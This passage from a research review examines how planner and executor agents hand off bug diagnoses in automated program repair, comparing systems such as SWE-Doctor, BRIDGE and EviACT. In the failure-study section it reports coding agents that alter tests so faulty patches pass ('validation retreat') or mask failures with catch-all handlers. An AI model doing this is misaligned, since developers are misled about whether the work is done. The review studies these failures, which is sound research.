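In the first, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58% of them severe. Cognition found that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. According to Yan, this is because a long history makes a model reason less well, and because a reviewer without the original instructions has to work backward from the code and can question choices the writer took for granted. The writer then uses its knowledge of the task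 to decide which findings to act on.

In the second, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one, as in Anthropic's advisor arrangement. Cognition got reasonable results by giving the stronger model a copy of the full context and encouraging broad questions, such as what to do next. Some information was still lost when the cheaper model had never opened an important file, because the stronger one often made up theories about the file instead of telling the cheaper model to read it and ask again. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for the main role because it was poor at choosing when to consult the stronger model and what to ask. Pairs of leading models from different companies did better.

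These are a company's reports about its own products, and the post includes no comparison that outsiders could check. They do help explain the conflict over context. An executor continuing the planner's reasoning needs the planner's evidence, while an agent looking for mistakes in the result may do better without it. Yan also found that managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions, which backfired when the manager didn't know the code well. A planner that specifies an exact edit after a shallow investigation would make the same mistake.

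### Useful repairs with false explanations

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports cases in which the patch was good but the diagnosis behind it was false. The discussion so far has treated a lost diagnosis as leading to a worse patch.

The clearest example concerns the C++ library nlohmann/json. Inserting several values into one of the library's arrays returns an iterator, which marks a position in the array. Gao had a model write notes about a bug in this operation and gave them to a repair run. Gao tested two kinds of note, and both attempts succeeded with each kind, compared with one of two attempts without a note. Each successful patch worked in all 32 situations tested. However, the notes wrongly attributed the bug to the returned iterator. When Gao checked the original code separately, the iterator was correct in all 32 situations, but the array was correct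 in only 20.

Two attempts per condition are too few to show that the notes helped, but one good patch alongside a false explanation is enough to prove that the two can occur together.

Gao then tested which part of a note was useful, using two tasks with two notes each. Each repair run received the full note, only the section describing a compatible repair, or no note.

| What the repair run received | Successful repairs | After recovering code rejected for its format |
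|---|---|---|
| Repair section only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Full note | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No note | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The middle column gives the original results. The last column also includes code that the workflow had rejected only because the model marked it incorrectly.

On these tasks, removing most of the note improved the result. This looks like the opposite of the FORECAST result, where an explanation with no stated fix helped greatly. The reason may be that FORECAST computed its explanations from recorded runs, while a language model wrote Gao's notes and could get the cause wrong. An executor may do better with a correct instruction alone than with the same instruction mixed with false statements.

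But Gao's experiment can't establish this, because shortening a note removes misleading statements, makes the repair advice more prominent and changes the presentation all at once. Gao also chose the two tasks because notes had already helped on them, and reused the old notes. On three other tasks, in C, C++ and Rust, two kinds of note led to no repairs, while the version without a note fixed one. Fresh notes for a bug in the Python library more-itertools produced no repair in six attempts. Most of these tests used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model by current standards.

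Gao tested more directly whether a model that chooses the right patch also understands what the patches do. The model received four new tasks, each with three ready-made patches. After running some checks, it had to choose a patch and predict how each of the three would do on each of three checks. It tried every task twice under each of two sets of instructions. Under both sets, it chose the right patch in six of eight attempts. It also got all nine predictions right in three of the eight attempts under one set, and in none under the other. So the model often chose the right patch without correctly working out what the patches would do.

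### What a good patch proves about the diagnosis

A patch can correct the cause of a bug even if the planner misunderstood the bug, the handoff record was inaccurate, or the executor didn't rely on the accurate part of it. These failures may not matter to a team that only wants this one bug fixed, but they matter once somebody reuses the explanation, for instance to look for the same mistake elsewhere. A developer who believed the notes about nlohmann/json would search for faulty iterators and miss other operations that damage the array.

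A patch that merely passes the tests proves even less. Gao examined a bug in Django, a Python web framework, where calling `flush` on an output object, which should send its text on immediately, had no effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B's patch made every write flush automatically but did not fix the `flush` command. The patch passed because the official test checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. It also introduced a crash for output objects that can write but have no `flush` command. Devstral Small 2, another small model, fixed the command itself and passed the same test.

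An experiment on handoffs should therefore score the explanation separately from the patch, as Gao did by checking whether the original code contained the fault that the notes described. The shop bug allows the same kind of check. If the planner's diagnosis is right, `parse_items("")` returns `None` in the unpatched code and `shipping.py` crashes on the same order. A developer can confirm both before the executor writes any code.

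## Which handoff designs keep the diagnosis intact?

Most remedies tested so far change what the planner passes to the executor. This may be the full trace of the planner's work, a set of notes, a failing test, or a diagnosis backed by runs of the program. Others check the messages between agents or let the executor ask for missing information.

### The full trace or a set of notes

Yan gave no measurements for the advice to share full traces, but KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, have tested it. They interrupted an agent partway through 75 of the harder issues in SWE-bench Verified: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This left 181 half-finished repairs. A second agent then took over the edited files and the original issue, along with one of these:

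- nothing else
- the full trace of the first agent's run
- a summary in free text
- structured notes with fixed fields

A program filled in some fields, such as the changed files and the last test command, from the logs. The first agent's model filled in the rest, including the errors it had seen, what was still uncertain and what to do next.

The table shows how many of the 181 repairs ended in a working fix. The counts were converted from the published percentages. Qwen was the first agent throughout.

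| Second agent | Nothing else | Full trace | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77 | 89 | 80 | 79 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 62 | 89 | 79 | 81 |

These totals include 61 repairs that already worked when the first agent stopped, so the second agent only had to leave them alone. Another 110 were unfinished. On those, the three agents together succeeded in 83 of 330 attempts with the full trace, 70 with structured notes, 66 with a summary and 60 with none of these. The notes seem to have left out something useful that was in the trace.

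With the trace, the second agent also had much less to rediscover, and it read at most half as many tokens over the whole run as it did with no history. This was despite a first prompt of about 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. Notes cut the total by 42% to 63%, not counting the tokens used to write them.

Neither kind of notes was always better. In one pytest issue, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the second agent failed, though it succeeded when given the summary or the trace. In a Sphinx issue, only the structured notes led to a fix. They named the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial patch. Each combination ran only once in the main study, so luck may explain some of these cases. The evidence about planners is also indirect, because the first agent was an interrupted worker, not a planner with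 a finished diagnosis.

A trimmed trace might be a compromise. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single agent hid its old tool outputs and kept the rest of its history. The agent solved as many tasks as it did with a model-written summary, at about half the cost of the untrimmed run.

KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat the first agent's notes as evidence and check them against the code. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) takes the opposite approach, though not for bug repair. Its planner has to write a "decision-complete" plan that leaves the executor no judgment calls. If such a plan said to add a guard to `total`, the executor would have neither the evidence nor the permission to object.

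### A failing test

A test loses less information at a handoff than a written description does, because it specifies the input and expected result in code that several agents can pass along without rewording. The executor can also run the test to see the failure, even if the planner's summary left out the error message or the path to the crash.

*ExecCritic* (2026), in which one agent writes tests and another repairs the code, gives an example from Django. On databases without an XOR operation, Django's substitute was true only when exactly one condition held, but it should be true whenever an odd number of conditions hold. An instruction to "support more than two conditions" doesn't specify that rule, so the test agent's test makes it explicit by checking three, four and five identical conditions.

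Google's repair agent, Passerine, produced plausible fixes for 17 of 23 bugs when it received a generated reproduction test, and for 13 without one, according to *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025). When a test was available, 33% of the runs that used it led to a plausible fix, compared with 2% of those that didn't. But runs that were going badly may never have reached the test, so this gap probably overstates the test's effect.

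The Google study handed over only tests it had classed as plausible. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave mini-SWE-agent, running GPT-5.4, unfiltered tests from three leading generators for 100 bugs. The agent resolved 74 bugs with tests it wrote itself, and 71, 71 and 73 with tests from the generators. These differences could be due to chance, but the specialized generators brought no visible benefit.

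One reason is that 30 to 58 of the 100 issues, depending on the generator, had a wrong test, meaning one that still failed after the developers' fix. An executor that tries to pass a wrong test has to deviate from the correct code, like the agent whose test required a blank invoice. On these issues, the agent resolved two or three fewer bugs than it did with its own tests.

A correct test can also mislead if it is too narrow. In Django, Chinese characters in a data field appeared as escape codes on two pages, an editable form and a read-only display. The generated test covered only the form. The agent corrected the form's code, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, so the read-only page stayed broken.

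*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures this weakness by writing plausible but incorrect fixes and checking which ones pass a generated test. The method relies on the developers' fix, which a planner doesn't have. But a planner can run its test on the obvious symptom patch, and if the patch passes, the test is too narrow. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that even a good test stops being an independent check once the executor has used it to write the patch.

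### SWE-Doctor: from tests to diagnosis records

Guo and colleagues concluded that the executor needs more than a test its patch must pass. Their system, SWE-Doctor, runs its tests in a debugger and gives the executor the findings.

1. A model lists the separate behaviors that the issue asks for. For each one, it finds the files and functions most likely to be involved.
2. It writes a test for each behavior, runs it, and revises it until it fails for the intended reason. SWE-Doctor drops tests that fail before they reach the relevant code, for instance because of a missing package.
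3. A debugging agent runs each remaining test in Python's debugger. It sets breakpoints, inspects values and works backward from the failure to a suspected fault. If it tries to reach a conclusion from the source code alone, SWE-Doctor sends it back to collect evidence from a run.
4. The agent's findings become a diagnosis record. The record has fields for the suspected location, the observed failure, the path from the fault to the failure, the effects a change might have on related code, and a suggested direction for the fix. It also includes values seen in the debugger.
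5. An ordinary mini-SWE-agent writes the patch. It receives the list of behaviors, the likely locations and the records. Where these disagree about the place to edit, it has to compare them with the code and decide. Before submitting, it checks the patch against every behavior on the list.

The executor can therefore still search the code and reject the diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues tested SWE-Doctor on 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the share resolved.

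| Model | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Verified, SWE-Doctor | Pro, mini-SWE-agent | Pro, SWE-Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 77.5% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 70.0% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 77.3% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 78.2% | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| Average | 73.7% | 75.7% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

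On Verified, the average gain was about nine bugs, and with GPT-5.4 it was only three. On Pro, four models resolved 10 to 15 more bugs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved one more. SWE-Doctor cost $0.64 per issue on Pro, compared with $0.52 for mini-SWE-agent. On Verified, it cost nearly twice as much as mini-SWE-agent ($0.43 versus $0.23). The Pro result is good evidence for the whole design on harder bugs, though Guo and colleagues didn't run mini-SWE-agent with more attempts at an equal budget.

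To separate the tests from the records, they removed one part at a time on 50 Pro issues with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| SWE-Doctor | 28 |
| Tests from one of the three other generators | 23 or 24 |
| Own tests, but no diagnosis records | 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 |

The tests and the records each seem to add about four resolved issues. Guo and colleagues also say that the tests help mainly when they are correct, and the records mainly when the tests are wrong. But their percentages fit groups of only 15 and 32 issues. With correct tests, the version without records resolved one more issue than mini-SWE-agent, and adding the records made no difference. With wrong tests, adding the records raised the number of resolved issues from 13 to 17.

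The main experiment provides better evidence that a wrong test can still be useful. On Pro issues with wrong tests, SWE-Doctor raised the resolve rate across all five models from 48.4% to 57.6%. If a test wrongly expects a blank invoice for an empty order, running it in the debugger still shows `parse_items` returning `None`. The record preserves that observation, and the executor doesn't have to make the test pass.

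### Reviewing the record before it crosses

A diagnosis can be wrong even if the handoff preserves it. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer to the planner's side of a system for repairing security flaws. Three agents separately trace how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, write a program that reproduces the flaw, and list the inputs to block and the behavior to preserve. The reviewer checks that all the findings concern the same flaw, partly by running the reproducer again. It is not allowed to treat agreement between agents as evidence or to confirm a claim that rests only on the original report. The approved record is the only diagnostic output that the patching side receives.

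With the model GLM-5.2, EviRepair fixed 168 of 230 flaws. It fixed 159 when a single agent did the diagnosis, 156 when a single agent did the patching, and 140 when one agent did everything. The one-agent result is presumably the same run as that of OpenCode, a ready-made coding tool, because the scores match in all three programming languages. Other differences between the tools may therefore explain part of the gap between 140 and 168. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, EviRepair fixed only three more flaws than OpenCode. None of these tests removed only the review.

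On a second benchmark, EviRepair's gains were among the largest for null-pointer errors, which are similar to the shop bug. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the crash and its cause. EviRepair helped least with buffer overflows, where the crash usually happens at the place that needs fixing.

### BRIDGE: looking for gaps between agents

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, check the messages themselves. Their system starts from a list of facts that the task requires and the agent responsible for each. As the agents work, it builds a dependency graph, in which nodes stand for required facts, messages and tool results, and arrows show who produced, received and used them. It looks for three kinds of gap. In the shop program they might be:

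- **Missing:** the planner never mentions that the order has to be empty.
- **Misrouted:** the planner tells the reviewer but not the executor.
- **Unused:** the executor receives the fact, but its work never draws on it.

BRIDGE takes the earliest gap and considers repairs, such as asking the sender or adding the fact to the message. To find out which repairs are worthwhile, Su and colleagues damaged handoffs in recorded runs and continued each run with and without the repair. They then scored every type of repair:

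*u* = *h* − 0.25*n* − 2*d* − 0.25*c*

Here *h* is the share of runs that the repair rescued, *n* the share it left unchanged and *d* the share it ruined. The cost *c* is set to 1. BRIDGE makes a repair only if *u* is positive, at most 5% of the trials did harm, and there were at least five trials. It then checks whether the gap has closed and, if it hasn't, sends the original message.

Su and colleagues tested how well BRIDGE and other methods detect broken handoffs in 562 traces from the MAST data, half of which had one. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults caught. BRIDGE scored 68.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 69.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, while the best competing methods scored 68.7% and 69.4%. Calling every trace faulty would catch every fault and be right half the time, for an F1 of 66.7%, so none of these methods detects broken handoffs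 well.

BRIDGE used 32% to 42% fewer tokens per trace than the competing methods that call the model twice, but about a third more than asking the model once, which scored 62.5% and 67.5%.

These scores are weak evidence about diagnoses, because few of the traces are bug repairs. MetaGPT, which writes new programs, produced 364 of the traces, and HyperAgent produced only 14. BRIDGE also needs the list of required facts in advance, and it would forward a false diagnosis that filled every item.

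In full runs, BRIDGE raised the success rate on SILO-BENCH, a test of information sharing, from 63.3% to 75.6% with DeepSeek and from 68.9% to 77.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra. The GPT result is puzzling because BRIDGE spent no tokens rewriting messages in those runs. Su and colleagues' headline figure of 2.0% extra tokens leaves out the calls used to find gaps. Including those calls, BRIDGE used 20.4% more tokens with GPT and 50.5% more with DeepSeek. Repairing every gap without using the score lowered DeepSeek's success rate to 56.7%, below its rate with no repairs, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

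### Letting the executor ask

In the trials behind BRIDGE's score, asking the sender for missing information rescued 8 of 52 runs with DeepSeek and 10 of 40 with GPT, and ruined none. BRIDGE still ruled out asking because its formula subtracts penalties for the tokens used and for every run that doesn't change. With DeepSeek, *u* is 0.15 − 0.21 − 0.25, or about −0.31. A team that cares more about fixing bugs than saving tokens could reasonably choose other weights.

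Su and colleagues also tested two simpler methods on 90 tasks from each benchmark. In one, a reviewer questions the sender when it judges a message unclear. In the other, the receiving agent sees earlier messages as well as the latest one. On TeamBench, whose software tasks have a planner, an executor and a verifier, asking questions led to four more successes with DeepSeek and two more with GPT. Showing earlier messages led to five more with DeepSeek and two more with GPT. On SILO-BENCH, asking questions slightly lowered success with both models, while showing earlier messages helped one model and hurt the other. The gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

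The planner may have finished running before the executor needs more detail. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an executor that meets an unexpected result can start the planner again, but the new planner gets the current state of the code and may not have a record of what the first one ruled out. Saving the planner's trace to a file would let the executor look up details without a long first prompt, much as CT-Repair lets its agents search their history. KC and Budathoki didn't test notes and a searchable trace together, though their results make the combination attractive.

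### A handoff record for the shop bug

A record that draws on these designs could look like this for the empty order:

```
CAUSE      parse_items (parser.py) returns None for an empty line.
           orders.py and basket.py pass it on. total (invoice.py)
           then tries to loop over it.
TRIGGER    The order line is an empty string.
EVIDENCE   On the unpatched code, parse_items("") returns None and
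           total(None) gives the error in the bug report.
REJECTED   basket.py: the value is already None when it arrives.
REQUIRED   An empty order totals 0 (from the bug report).
           Other orders give the same totals as before.
CALLERS    shipping.py counts the same value and also crashes.
CHANGE     Return [] in parse_items. A guard in total would leave
           shipping.py broken.
TEST       pytest test_empty_order.py   (both tests fail now)
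```

```python
# test_empty_order.py
from parser import parse_items
from invoice import total
from shipping import count_items

def test_invoice():
    assert total(parse_items("")) == 0

def test_shipping():
    assert count_items(parse_items("")) == 0
```

The guard in `total` passes `test_invoice` but fails `test_shipping`. Neither test checks that the return value is a list, so an executor whose patch returned an empty tuple would pass too.

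The line about other orders is there because a patch can remove the reported failure and break something else. In *Vul4Py* (2026), 119 patches blocked a security exploit, but 15 of them failed the project's own tests. Some of those 15 may have been correct but failed an overly strict test.

The fields don't all have equal support.

| Field | Support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Experimental | Smytzek and colleagues found that FORECAST's chains helped much less without their order or mechanism |
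| Trigger | Partial | FORECAST's chains can include it, but nobody removed it alone |
| Evidence | Partial | SWE-Doctor did worse without its records, which contain debugger values and much else |
| Rejected hypotheses | Only reasonable | Full traces, which include failed attempts, beat notes, but the reason is unknown |
| Required behavior | Mixed | SWE-Doctor's tests for each behavior helped, but Bruno and colleagues saw no clear loss without expected behavior |
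| Other callers | Only reasonable | Cases such as the Django display page |
| Change | Experimental, if complete | Bruno and colleagues found that partial fixes made no difference |
| Failing test | Experimental, if correct | Passerine and *ORACLE-SWE* gained from good tests, while unfiltered ones didn't help mini-SWE-agent |

Planners are likely to leave some of these fields out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents worked out with a verified list of what their plans should cover. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to edit, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Coverage fell in the same order for two other agents. A scaffold can return a record with an empty field to the planner and run the test on the unpatched code before the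 executor starts. It can also repeat the record during a long run, since reminders of a general plan helped executors.

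## When a patch fails, does returning to diagnosis help?

When a patch fails its tests, a repair system can write another patch from the same diagnosis or diagnose the bug again. Diagnosing again leads to a working fix in some cases, especially after several failed patches. But no experiment on real repositories seems to have shown that it fixes more bugs than spending the same money on more patches or on a fresh start.

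The way a patch fails can help show whether to revise the patch or return to diagnosis. Suppose the planner correctly blames `parse_items`, but the executor makes it return a list with one empty string. The invoice test still fails, now with an error about a missing price. The edit has changed the behavior in the right place and only needs correcting. Suppose instead that the planner wrongly blames the line in `basket.py` that passes the list along. The executor rewrites that line, and the test fails at the same place with the original message. Further versions of that edit are unlikely to help.

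The guard in `total` never leads to this choice, because it passes the reported test.

### Who decides to go back

Some systems leave the decision to the model. An early example comes from Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024), in *RepairAgent*, whose agent moves through three states, each with its own tools:

1. In "Understand the bug", the agent reads the failing tests and the code until it states a hypothesis about the cause.
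2. In "Collect information to fix the bug", it looks for code that could help with a fix.
3. In "Try to fix the bug", it submits a patch and RepairAgent runs the tests. If they fail, RepairAgent undoes the edit. It can also ask the model for up to 30 variants of a patch and test those too.

After a failure, the agent chooses whether to submit another patch, collect more information under the same hypothesis, or discard the hypothesis and return to the first state. By default, it has 40 cycles, each with one request to the model and one tool call.

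The original version of RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5 and correctly fixed 164 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J. It submitted an average of 6 patches for the bugs it fixed and 17 for the others, so it often kept patching after many failures. The averages don't show how often it changed its hypothesis between patches. On a sample of 100 bugs, RepairAgent fixed 21 with the three states and 14 without them, and removing them nearly doubled the cost. Bouzenia and colleagues explain that the agent without states often proposed a fix before it had collected any information. The test is therefore better evidence for diagnosing before the first patch than for returning to diagnosis after a patch fails.

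Other systems return to diagnosis after a set pattern of failures. *EviACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a failing test to pick three suspicious pieces of code, and its patching agent may edit only those. The agent tries again with the compiler's message if a patch doesn't compile, or with the test output if it compiles but fails the test for the bug. After repeated test failures with the same three pieces of code, EviACT returns to localization and reconsiders them, if some of its budget remains. This is narrower than a full re-diagnosis because it reconsiders where the fault is without requiring a new explanation of why the program fails.

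With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, EviACT returned to diagnosis on about 45 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (15%), after its earlier patches had all failed. It then resolved about 11 of them (24%), which raised its final resolve rate by 3.6 points, to 81.0%. But the main experiments don't show how many of those 11 it would have resolved by writing more patches for the code it first suspected. In one case study, a version without EviACT's checks wrote 19 failed patches for the wrong file before its budget ran out, so writing more patches without returning to diagnosis can be a waste.

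Meng and colleagues also compared enforced rules with advice. In the advisory version, the agent saw the same suspects, compiler messages and test results, but nothing stopped it from moving on. It resolved 72.7% of the issues, 8.3 percentage points less than the full system, so leaving the decision to the model seems to reduce performance. But the comparison covers all of EviACT's checks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of returning to localization.

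A failure count doesn't show whether the diagnosis or the edit was wrong. Meng and colleagues read 200 of EviACT's remaining failures, drawn from four benchmarks, and found that 45% had missed the code that needed changing. Another 39% had found the right code but changed it incorrectly. Returning to localization would not have helped the second group and might have led the agent away from the right code.

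A third approach is to have a model judge what the failure means. *RESKILL* (2026) does this for agents that carry out interactive tasks, not for code repair. When a task still fails after a repair, the model is prompted to judge whether the repair missed the problem, partly helped or exposed a new failure. The model may add a new hypothesis only if the record of the failed retest supports it. In the shop program, the error about a missing price would suggest partial progress, and the unchanged message after the edit to `basket.py` would suggest a miss.

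Any of these rules can fail if the test is wrong. *Repeton* (2025) reports that its pipeline could reject several valid patches when the agent had failed to reproduce the error. A system should check its reproduction test before it gives up on a diagnosis, especially if the agent wrote that test.

### An invented example

A calculation shows how quickly failed patches should reduce confidence in a diagnosis. Suppose the planner's diagnosis is right with probability 0.7, and a patch succeeds with probability 0.6 if the diagnosis is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats patch attempts as independent.

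Before any patch, the chance of a wrong diagnosis followed by a failed patch is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The chance of a right diagnosis followed by a failed patch is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Once a patch has failed, one of these two things must have happened, so the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.28), or about 0.50. After *k* failures, it is

*P*(wrong) = 0.3 × 0.95ᵏ / (0.3 × 0.95ᵏ + 0.7 × 0.4ᵏ)

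| Failed patches so far | Diagnosis is wrong | Next patch works | At least one of the next three works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 54% |
| 2 | 71% | 21% | 37% |
| 3 | 85% | 13% | 26% |

After a patch fails, re-diagnosis improves the next patch's chances if the new diagnosis is more likely to be right than the old one now is. If a new diagnosis were again right 70% of the time, a single failure would be enough to justify it, because the next patch would work 44% of the time under the new diagnosis and 32% under the old one.

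But a diagnosis usually costs more than a patch. In iSWE, the Java system with one agent to locate code and one to edit it, finding the code accounted for about 95% of the cost. Suppose the difference is smaller, and a new diagnosis plus one patch costs as much as three patches. After one failure, trying three more patches is the better choice, because there is a 54% chance that at least one works. After two failures, that chance falls to 37%, and a new diagnosis is better, with a 44% chance of success.

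Assuming that patches are independent overstates how much retries help. In CT-Repair, nearly a third of the patch pairs that models wrote from the same strategy for single-function bugs were identical. Resubmitting a failed patch can't succeed and reveals nothing new about the diagnosis. A system with an attempt limit should therefore count only distinct patches, treating those that differ only in variable names as the same patch.

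### How agents persist with a failing plan

Agents have often been slow to change course by themselves. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed to resolve. They found 342 failures and sorted them into 25 kinds. They used published runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the failure rates are out of date.

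Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, tended to fail early. More than half of its failed issues involved a localization error, which its design gave it no way to go back and correct. For the other two tools, OpenHands and a simpler agent from Anthropic, about half of the failed issues involved errors in testing and revising patches. OpenHands' share of failures at this stage rose from 27% on easy issues to 64% on hard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of all failures to flawed reasoning, which often kept an agent on a plan that wasn't working.

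Four of their 25 kinds bear directly on what an agent does when it is stuck:

- In "evasive repair", the agent hides the failure behind a null check or a broad error handler. This is a symptom patch, like the guard in `total`.
- In "non-progressive iteration", it keeps submitting nearly identical patches.
- In "blind strategy switching", it abandons its approach after a failure and tries something unrelated, without building on what it has learned.
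- In "validation retreat", it changes the test so that its faulty patch will pass.

One evasive repair was to the part of Django that converts database records to text. The code requested only the key of each related record, but a user's custom settings required more data, and the conflict raised an error. The agent wrapped the request in a handler that caught and ignored any error, which stopped the crash but left the conflict in place.

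An agent can also return to diagnosis too readily, as in blind strategy switching. A new diagnosis is little more than another guess if it ignores the evidence from the last patch.

Long runs rarely recovered. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds, but took 54 rounds to reach the same share of its failed ones. This suggests that 25 rounds without a working patch would have been a reasonable point for OpenHands to reconsider its plan. The extra rounds weren't necessarily useless, though, since harder issues probably take longer whatever the agent does.

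### A second agent to question the plan

Liu and colleagues at Beihang then built a pair of agents to break these loops. An Executor works on the issue and an Expert checks its reasoning, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Executor's instructions require it to consult the Expert at key points, such as before it writes a fix or when it gets stuck. The Expert also reviews the history every 25 rounds, which can happen only once in a run because each run is limited to 40 rounds. The Expert's prompt explains each kind of failure from the study.

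The pair resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve in a single published run. A second run of OpenHands would probably have resolved some of them by chance, and the study reports no plain rerun with the same model, so the result is weaker evidence for a second opinion than it looks. Chance also explained most of the issues that GPT-5 mini seemed to resolve only without a plan.

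The study's only comparison is OpenHands with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which resolved 7 of the 108 issues. That result seems too low to be a useful baseline. The 108 issues are in effect a random sample of the 235 that OpenHands failed across the full benchmark. At the same rate, Claude 4 Sonnet would have resolved about 15 of the 235, raising the score from 53% to 56% at most. Yet the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.4% on the same benchmark in SWE-agent. The scaffolds differ, but something in the setup may also have lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's result.

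The 24 successes also include help that came before any patch had failed. In one Django issue, the agent had to pass security settings to a database program. The Executor planned to send them as command-line arguments, and the Expert replied that the program reads them from environment variables. This correction was useful, but it came from reviewing a plan, not from returning to diagnosis. In six other cases, the original agent had misread its test output, a mistake that a second reader can catch without a new theory of the bug. Five cases had originally been evasive repairs, and these are the best evidence that a reviewer can redirect an agent from a bug's symptom to its cause.

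### Why a second diagnosis may repeat the first mistake

The invented example assumed that a new diagnosis would be as good as the first and independent of it. *DistDebug-Bench* gives good reason to doubt that it would be independent. Its agents diagnose 120 real bugs in distributed systems by naming the blocks of code responsible. The results apply to re-diagnosis only by inference, because the agents write no patches and so have no failed patch to learn from.

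Each agent diagnosed every bug three times from scratch. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, found an average of 72.6% of the responsible blocks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of finding a block, the best of three attempts would find about 98%. The actual figure was 76.5%, even with the best attempt for each bug chosen in hindsight. Across the six models compared, choosing the best of three added 3.8 to 7.1 points. Fresh attempts at the same bug usually had the same result.

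If we treat each diagnosis as either right or wrong, we can roughly estimate that two further attempts would correct 14% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong diagnoses and 21% of GPT-5.4's. If, in the calculation above, re-diagnosis corrects a wrong diagnosis 15% of the time and never spoils a right one, then after two failed patches the new diagnosis would be right about 40% of the time, and the next patch would work 27% of the time. That is better than the 21% for one more patch under the old diagnosis but worse than the 37% for three more, which we assumed would take the same resources as re-diagnosing and patching once. A planner that learns from the failed patches should do better, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

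Part of the problem is that agents commit early to one area of the code. *DistDebug-Bench* analyzes 124 recorded runs to see whether the final diagnosis included either of the first two source files the agent opened. It did in 98 runs, of which 71 succeeded. In the other 26, the agent blamed files it had opened later or not at all, and only 9 succeeded. Runs that moved on from the first files therefore failed more often than they succeeded, perhaps because agents have to search further on harder bugs. Most of these runs used OpenCode, which the main experiment paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so newer models may be less prone to committing early.

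A bug report can lead separate attempts to search the same wrong code, as happened with a bug in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. One server ended up with data that the others lacked. The report described how the servers elect a leader, so several runs searched the election and synchronization code and built a coherent explanation there. The cause was in a shutdown function elsewhere, which kept an old database in memory across a restart. Two runs of GPT-5.3-Codex began with similar searches, but only the one that also searched for "shutdown" found the cause, while the other stayed with the synchronization code.

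A second diagnosis that is wrong may be worse than none. In the small repair test on six bugs mentioned earlier, the agent edited the right block in 9 of 18 attempts with a good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with none and 0 of 18 with a poor one. The difference between two and zero could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that an executor may do better starting without a diagnosis than continuing with one that has already failed.

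### Retries and restarts at equal cost

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies mistakes in models' written reasoning, provides the most direct comparison found outside code repair. When a model retried 1,068 failed problems, it recovered 18.5% with a diagnosis of the mistake and 15.1% without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), but it amounts to only about 36 problems. The experiment also didn't test whether a new diagnosis works better than an old one, which is the choice a repair system faces.

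*Detection Is Not Enough* also offers an explanation for the small gain. At most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. In the rest, the first false equation was in the first step, or no one could locate a false equation. Fixing such an answer means redoing the whole problem, which the model has just failed to solve. A patch built on a wrong diagnosis similarly contains little worth keeping.

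The SAGE method from the LivePlan study comes closer to re-diagnosis in code repair, because a stronger model read an earlier run and then wrote a new plan. SAGE helped one executor and slightly hurt the other two. But the model also wrote new plans for issues that the executor had already resolved, so SAGE's totals combine failed repairs that the new plan fixed with successful repairs that it broke.

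A fair test would compare three ways of continuing from the same set of failed patches, each with the same budget. The first would write more patches from the old diagnosis, the second would diagnose the bug again using the failed patches and test output, and the third would start over with only the bug report. Researchers should also check how often the new diagnosis differs from the old one. Otherwise, if re-diagnosis failed, they couldn't tell whether the planner had repeated its mistake or the executor had failed to use a better diagnosis.

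### What to send back to the planner

If the executor returns a bug, the planner needs to know what has already failed. When RepairAgent kept new information for only one cycle, it fixed 6 of 100 sample bugs, compared with 21 when it kept everything. With the shorter memory, it repeated its own searches and got file names wrong. The test removed all kinds of information, not only the record of failed patches, but a planner that restarts without any of this information would face the same problem.

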